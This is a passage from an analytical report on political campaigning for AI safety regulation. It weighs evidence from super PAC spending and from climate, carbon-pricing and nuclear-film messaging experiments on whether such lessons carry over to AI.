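1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 / 17) ≈ 0.23, or 23 points

Bores's defeat in the June primary is just as hard to interpret, because he had several rivals and some of the advertisements voters saw were about immigration. The result can't show what would have happened if the only argument had been about his AI law. In November 2025, Weigel thought that the industry's attack had given Bores a boost (*Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, 2025), but he later lost. Public First had spent $15 million to help him, while Leading the Future had spent $8 million to beat him, so opponents of regulation could claim that voters rejected AI safety even when its supporters had more money.

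In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that candidates weren't clearly winning or losing because of AI alone. A committee could learn more from a field experiment. To isolate the effect of the AI message, it would have to randomly assign some areas to see an advertisement about AI and others to see one for the same candidate on a different subject.

A committee can also help elect a candidate without getting the policy it wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became Florida's governor-elect, but he later backed state AI regulations that its funders opposed. A committee may still have influence after its candidates lose. After the election, the group's spokesman said that AI regulation couldn't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents therefore need only 41 senators to block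 a bill, even if most voters want it.

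## Do lessons from climate, nuclear and other campaigns carry over to AI?

Campaigners for AI safety rules have few tests of their own messages, so they often borrow lessons from older campaigns. The advocacy page that warned against the word "ban" probably took its figures from a climate survey, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite the nuclear-war film *The Day After* as a success. These lessons may not apply to AI, even if they hold for climate change or nuclear weapons.

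### What has to be alike

A result from another campaign carries over to AI only if the message works for the same reason in both cases. Suppose a retired general persuades Republicans about climate change because they had thought only liberals cared about it. He would add much less to a warning about AI if Republicans had never thought of AI safety as a liberal cause.

Even if the reason is the same, the size of the effect can depend on:

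- how many people already agree, since a message can only win over the rest
- how far the parties have divided, since people who follow their party have less reason to listen to anyone else
- how visible the harm is, since people can check a warning about floods against what they see
- what the remedy costs the public, since a rule that raises fuel bills is harder to sell than one that mainly burdens a few companies.

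AI differs from climate change in most of these respects. Majorities of both parties already want more AI rules, and AI companies would be the first to pay for safety testing. But few people have seen anything that resembles losing control of AI, and a pause could cost the public far more than testing would.

### New reasons for an old policy

Climate researchers once had high hopes for reframing. As McCright (2016) recounts, Nisbet predicted in 2009 that new frames, repeated by trusted media and opinion leaders, could create the public engagement that climate policy needed. Others advised campaigners to match the frame to each audience's values.

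Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, ran two experiments with 1,664 Americans, or 1,675 according to Climate Home News. They randomly assigned people to texts that justified climate policy by the climate risks it would reduce or by its benefits for the economy, communities or health. They then measured support for policy and willingness to change behaviour and to act as an environmental citizen. None of the alternative justifications did significantly better than climate risk, even among people who doubted that climate change was serious.

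The experiments don't show that arguments for climate policy have no effect, because the comparison was with another argument. They could also have missed a small advantage. Even if both experiments used all four texts, only about 416 people would have read each one. The smallest difference the pooled results had an 80% chance of detecting would then be:

2.8 × √(2 / 416) ≈ 0.19 standard deviations

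Warnings about AI raised support for government action by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations. Bernauer and McGrath could have missed an effect of that size when they tested new justifications for climate policy.

Climate campaigners have been advised to keep climate risk as their main justification, partly because scientists and governments have invested so heavily in it. That advice doesn't carry over well to AI safety, which has no single established justification. Campaigners already cite risks to jobs, children and national security, as well as the risk of extinction.

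The explanation for the result may carry over to AI better than the result itself. Bernauer and McGrath think people have heard so many competing claims about climate change that one more text changes little, except perhaps among those who know little or have weak opinions. Americans' general concern about AI has been level since 2023, so one more text may not change many people's views on AI in general. But few have heard the arguments about a particular bill on incident reporting, so opinions about it may be easier to change.

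In the climate data, a considerable share of people who doubted that climate change was serious still supported government action on it. Similarly, participants in the Engagious focus groups backed AI rules without fearing catastrophe. In both cases, a campaign could win support for a policy without first persuading people of how bad things might get.

### Eleven interventions in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They asked experts to suggest ways of encouraging climate action, chose 11, and randomly assigned 59,440 people to one of them or to a control group that read a literary passage. Each group had nearly 5,000 people, so the estimates are precise.

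| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Change against the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer | +2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | +2.6% |
| Willingness to share a climate fact online | Arousing negative emotions | +12.1% |
| Trees planted through a tedious number task | None | No increase |

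The easiest action increased the most. Several interventions reduced tree planting, possibly because they left people less time for it. In an exploratory analysis that adjusted for the time the interventions took, five interventions increased tree planting.

Negative emotions made people more willing to share the climate fact, even if they generally didn't believe in climate change. But the same intervention reduced support for climate policies among people with low to moderate belief. An AI campaign that judged a frightening video by its shares could miss a loss of support among the people it most needed to persuade.

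The evidence for that loss is weaker than the evidence for the average effects, because Vlasceanu and colleagues had to estimate what people believed before the intervention. The finding also conflicts with the large review by Tannenbaum and colleagues, who found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. No AI experiment has settled whether frightening messages reduce support for safety rules among sceptics.

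The small effect on policy support probably carries over to AI. Support in the climate study averaged 72.2 on a scale from 0 to 100, so most participants already favored climate policies, as most Americans already favor AI rules. Voelkel and colleagues' American test of climate messages found similarly small gains, and the effects of warnings about AI were only slightly larger. No single message in these studies raised support by 15 points, so a campaign for AI testing has no precedent here for expecting a gain that large.

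It is less clear which interventions would work for AI. Writing a letter to a future generation suits a harm that builds up over a century, but many people who fear AI expect trouble within a few years. Interventions that make the danger feel closer seem easier to adapt, and the story of the Hugging Face break-in is one attempt to do this for AI.

A method's popularity among campaigners is weak evidence that it works. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a report on a later tournament, found that giving people feedback on their carbon footprints didn't change their behaviour, although the US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Wildlife Fund promote this method.

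### Moral arguments about climate

Experiments on moral reframing have had mixed results across issues, including climate change. *Moral Values and Ideology* (Reeves, 2024) reports two survey experiments on Americans, one with messages based on different moral values and one with a populist message that presented politics as a struggle between good and evil. Moral frames could influence attitudes to climate policy, but ideology was the strongest predictor of those attitudes in both experiments.

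Even if ideology explains most of the difference between two people's views, a message can still shift both of them slightly. But ideology's strength as a predictor suggests that reframing alone won't close a wide gap between liberals and conservatives.

Researchers also disagree about which moral arguments work. In one American experiment, secular moral arguments and arguments about economic fairness raised support for climate policy, but religious arguments didn't. Vlasceanu and colleagues tested an appeal to "binding" moral values, such as loyalty and authority, and it wasn't the most effective intervention on any outcome.

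For AI, these experiments matter mainly for measures that already divide the parties, such as a ban.

### "Tax" and "offset"

Many studies that compare names for a policy also change the policy itself. Three American experiments published in 2010 came closer to testing the effect of the name alone. Participants read about a charge that would raise the price of products such as flights and pay for cutting carbon dioxide. Some saw it called a carbon "tax" and others a carbon "offset".

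In the first experiment, the two descriptions also gave slightly different reasons for the charge. In the second, with 337 people, only the word for the charge changed. The table shows how many people chose a more expensive airline ticket that included the charge.

| | "Offset" | "Tax" |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 64% | 62% |
| Independents | 63% | 37% |
| Republicans | 58% | 26% |

The researchers also asked people to list their thoughts as they chose. Republicans who saw "tax" tended to think first of reasons to buy the cheaper ticket, and people who did so were less likely to pay the charge. The word may therefore have affected people's choices by changing what they thought of first.

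The 32-point difference among Republicans is uncertain. If they made up a quarter of the sample, as in the first experiment, about 42 saw each word, and the margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 42 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 42) ≈ 0.20, or 20 points

More importantly for a campaign that wants a law, the label affected support for making the charge compulsory much less than it affected people's choice of product. In the first experiment, it changed support for compulsion by 0.4 standard deviations among people who weren't Democrats, but changed product choices by 1.3 among independents and 2.0 among Republicans.

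*A carbon price by another name may seem sweeter* (Hardisty, Beall and colleagues, 2019) found, according to its subtitle, that consumers prefer "upstream offsets to downstream taxes". That comparison changes both the name of the charge and where it falls. AI safety rules are already "upstream", since they apply to developers and not to the people who use their products.

Renaming an AI rule would probably gain less support than renaming a carbon tax did, though nobody has measured it. The gain depends on how much people dislike the original word. Many Republicans had long disliked the word "tax." "Regulation" may put off some conservatives too, but the parties differ far less about regulating AI than about regulating business.

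### Conservative speakers in two districts

Most experiments on messengers take place in surveys. The Journalist's Resource describes a rare field trial by Matthew Goldberg, of the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, and three colleagues. They chose two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta, and randomly assigned ZIP codes to receive online ads or none.

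The video advertisements ran for a month in summer 2019. The speakers were a retired Air Force general, a former Republican congressman, an evangelical Christian academic and the Republican head of a centrist think tank. The general, for example, said rising seas were affecting military bases. People in the treated areas received about seven videos on average. The researchers then surveyed 1,600 people, half of them from the treated areas.

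| Belief | Republicans, advertisements | Republicans, none | Democrats, advertisements | Democrats, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 40% | 33% | 93% | 87% |
| People cause it | 29% | 19% | 85% | 76% |
| It will harm future generations | 41% | 25% | Not given | Not given |

If the 540 Republicans were evenly divided, the margins of error for the three differences are about 8, 7 and 8 points, respectively. The first difference (7 points) is therefore compatible with no effect, while the other two results are stronger. The true margins are probably wider because the researchers assigned whole ZIP codes rather than individuals.

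The trial can't show that the videos worked because of the speakers' politics. No participants saw liberals read the same scripts, and the content was chosen to appeal to Republicans. On the two questions with figures for both parties, belief rose nearly as much among Democrats as among Republicans, even though few Democrats were left to persuade. The videos may have worked simply because they were good advertisements.

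The campaign also reached a favourable audience. Grist reports that it targeted conservatives in the middle of the range of climate beliefs. Goldberg expects people in politically mixed places to be easier to persuade, and the trial didn't include a heavily Republican district. The trial also measured beliefs rather than support for a policy, and didn't test how long the effects lasted.

In *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire*, Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the data and concluded, more alarmingly, that the campaign backfired among white, middle-aged people. In the tenth of people their model predicted would respond worst, belief in global warming was 45 points lower among those who received the advertisements. In the tenth predicted to respond best, it was 64 points higher.

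Those figures are probably far too large. Harinen and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,600 people from the data with replacement, so the same person could appear more than once, and only then divided each sample into a part for training the model and a part for testing it. The chance that a person in the test part was also among the 1,280 training cases was:

1 − (1 − 1/1,600)^1,280 ≈ 0.55

The model was therefore often predicting the answers of people whose data had been used to train it. The paper's simpler analysis gives little evidence of a backfire. The estimated effect among white people was −0.8 points, practically zero. Among people aged 45 to 54 and 55 to 64, the effects were about −6 and −8 points, but the published standard errors imply margins of error of about 11 and 10 points.

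A conservative speaker would have fewer Republicans left to persuade on AI regulation than on climate, because more of them already support it. The climate videos raised the share of Republicans who thought global warming was real from 33% to 40%, a gain equal to about a tenth of those who hadn't thought so (7 / 67). In October 2026, 61% of Republicans wanted more or stricter AI regulation. Winning over a tenth of the other 39% would add about 4 points.

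That calculation assumes the remaining Republicans are as persuadable on AI as they were on climate change, which might not be true after President Trump's attacks on warnings about AI. If more Republicans come to see AI safety as the other side's cause, a general or a Republican senator could become more useful as a messenger, but Republicans would also be harder to persuade.

### What *The Day After* changed

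More than 80 million Americans watched *The Day After* on ABC in November 1983. Surveys from the time don't support the claim that it changed public opinion on policy.

*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes random national telephone surveys conducted on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, some before it and some after. Views of nuclear war and defence weapons didn't change much. The researchers also tracked messages to Congress, the White House, ABC and anti-nuclear groups, and found no new mass campaign. The only surprise was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped President Reagan.

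Another poll found the same support for a freeze on nuclear weapons after the film as before. The public may already have been growing less worried about nuclear war, since Powell reports in a master's thesis that Americans' expectation of one peaked in 1982 and was falling when the film was shown.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, looked at other outcomes and found larger changes. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war became more salient, and people were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, but felt less able to affect the outcome. Many of these changes occurred among people who hadn't watched, so the publicity and public debate about the film probably contributed.

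The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a film can put a subject on people's minds without changing what they want the government to do. The shift in intentions is also weaker evidence than a shift in behaviour. Schofield and Pavelchak had no comparison group unexposed to the publicity, and Crossen and colleagues found no sign that the intentions turned into a mass campaign.

Reagan's supporters had prepared a response to *The Day After*. Immediately after the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz told viewers that nuclear war was unacceptable and that American policy was designed to prevent it. Anti-nuclear groups had also prepared, with viewing parties and speakers' manuals. But the film showed a danger without showing how to avoid it, so supporters of disarmament and supporters of deterrence could both treat it as an argument for their own policy.

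A film about AI could have the same problem. A viewer frightened by a rogue AI might support safety tests, but she might also decide that America must build a stronger system before China does. Campaigners would need to explain their remedy while the film had people's attention, and their opponents would be promoting other remedies at the same time.

Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) presents the case that the film helped change American Cold War strategy. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that it left him greatly depressed. But the administration faced several other crises that autumn, and it still deployed new missiles in Europe after the broadcast. Reagan also wanted faster research on missile defence, which many anti-nuclear campaigners opposed.

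*The Day After* drew enormous attention, made nuclear war more salient and may have affected President Reagan, but AI campaigners can't cite it as proof that a frightening film wins public support for a policy. A film about AI would also struggle to reach as large an audience, since viewers no longer depend on a few television networks.

### Technologies nobody has heard of

Nanotechnology and genetically modified food might seem more like AI than climate change does, because both reached the public as unfamiliar technologies. People with no opinion may rely on the first description they hear and on whether they trust the people behind it. If so, a safety campaign should try to reach the public before the industry does.

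Chong and Druckman's experiments give some reason to doubt this, because the later of two competing messages usually had more influence. Trust may also matter less than expected, since Brodeur and colleagues' texts about AI had similar effects whether credited to scientists or to the news.

Reactions to earlier technologies can also be misleading. The survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggests that predictions of egalitarians' views of AI based on those reactions would have got the direction wrong.

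The comparison also fit AI in general better several years ago, before so many people used it and had opinions about it. It now fits better with particular proposals that most voters have never considered, such as independent audits or a limit on the size of training runs.

### Will AI divide the parties as climate change did?

Some of the climate lessons matter only if opinion on AI becomes as partisan as opinion on climate change. A Pew survey cited by The Journalist's Resource found that addressing climate change was a top concern for 49% of Democrats and Democratic leaners, but for 10% on the Republican side. Polls conducted in 2026 on AI rules found partisan gaps of 5 to 25 points, depending on the question.

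Besides those polls, people who think AI will be easier can point out that liberals and conservatives rated AI scientists much more similarly than they rated climate scientists. Critics of AI companies include both Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, so a Republican can support regulation without siding with the left. The remedies are also less threatening to most voters, since testing requirements apply to AI companies, whereas climate policy can require people to give up petrol cars.

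The opposing argument is that the issue had these features because the parties had barely taken positions on it. Opinion on climate change became more divided over time, and opinion on AI could too, now that a Republican president has attacked warnings about it. Industry money could deepen the division if it makes opposition to AI rules part of a party's programme. Solution aversion might also deepen it, once proposals for testing turn into a federal agency with inspectors and a budget.

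The first argument fits opinion in 2026 better. But polls taken soon after Trump's attacks can't show how years of such messages would affect opinion. If AI divides the parties, the split will probably appear first in judgements of the government's record, where the parties already differ most.

The table sets each lesson against the condition it depends on.

| Lesson | Evidence | Condition | Did AI meet it in 2026? |
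|---|---|---|---|
| A new justification adds little support | Bernauer and McGrath; Vlasceanu and colleagues on small effects generally | People have already heard the main arguments | Partly: for AI in general, but not for most specific rules |
| Alarm increases sharing more than policy support | Vlasceanu and colleagues | Sharing is easy, and some of the audience is sceptical | Probably, but no AI experiment has compared the two outcomes |
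| Moral reframing won't remove a wide ideological gap | Reeves | Ideology largely determines opinion | Mostly not, except on stricter measures such as a ban |
| A disliked label costs support on one side | The "tax" and "offset" experiments | One party already dislikes the word | Partly: "regulation" is less divisive for AI than for business |
| Advertisements with conservative speakers can change Republicans' beliefs | Goldberg's trial, described by The Journalist's Resource | Many Republicans doubt the problem but remain open to persuasion | Partly: most already want rules, and the rest may be harder to persuade |
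| A frightening film raises salience but not support for a policy | Schofield and Pavelchak; Crossen and colleagues | A huge audience sees it, and both sides offer a remedy | Both sides offered remedies, but no AI film had a comparable audience |
| Early messages shape opinion of a new technology | Plausible, but experiments on competing messages often favour the later one | People have no firm opinion yet | No for AI in general, yes for many specific rules |
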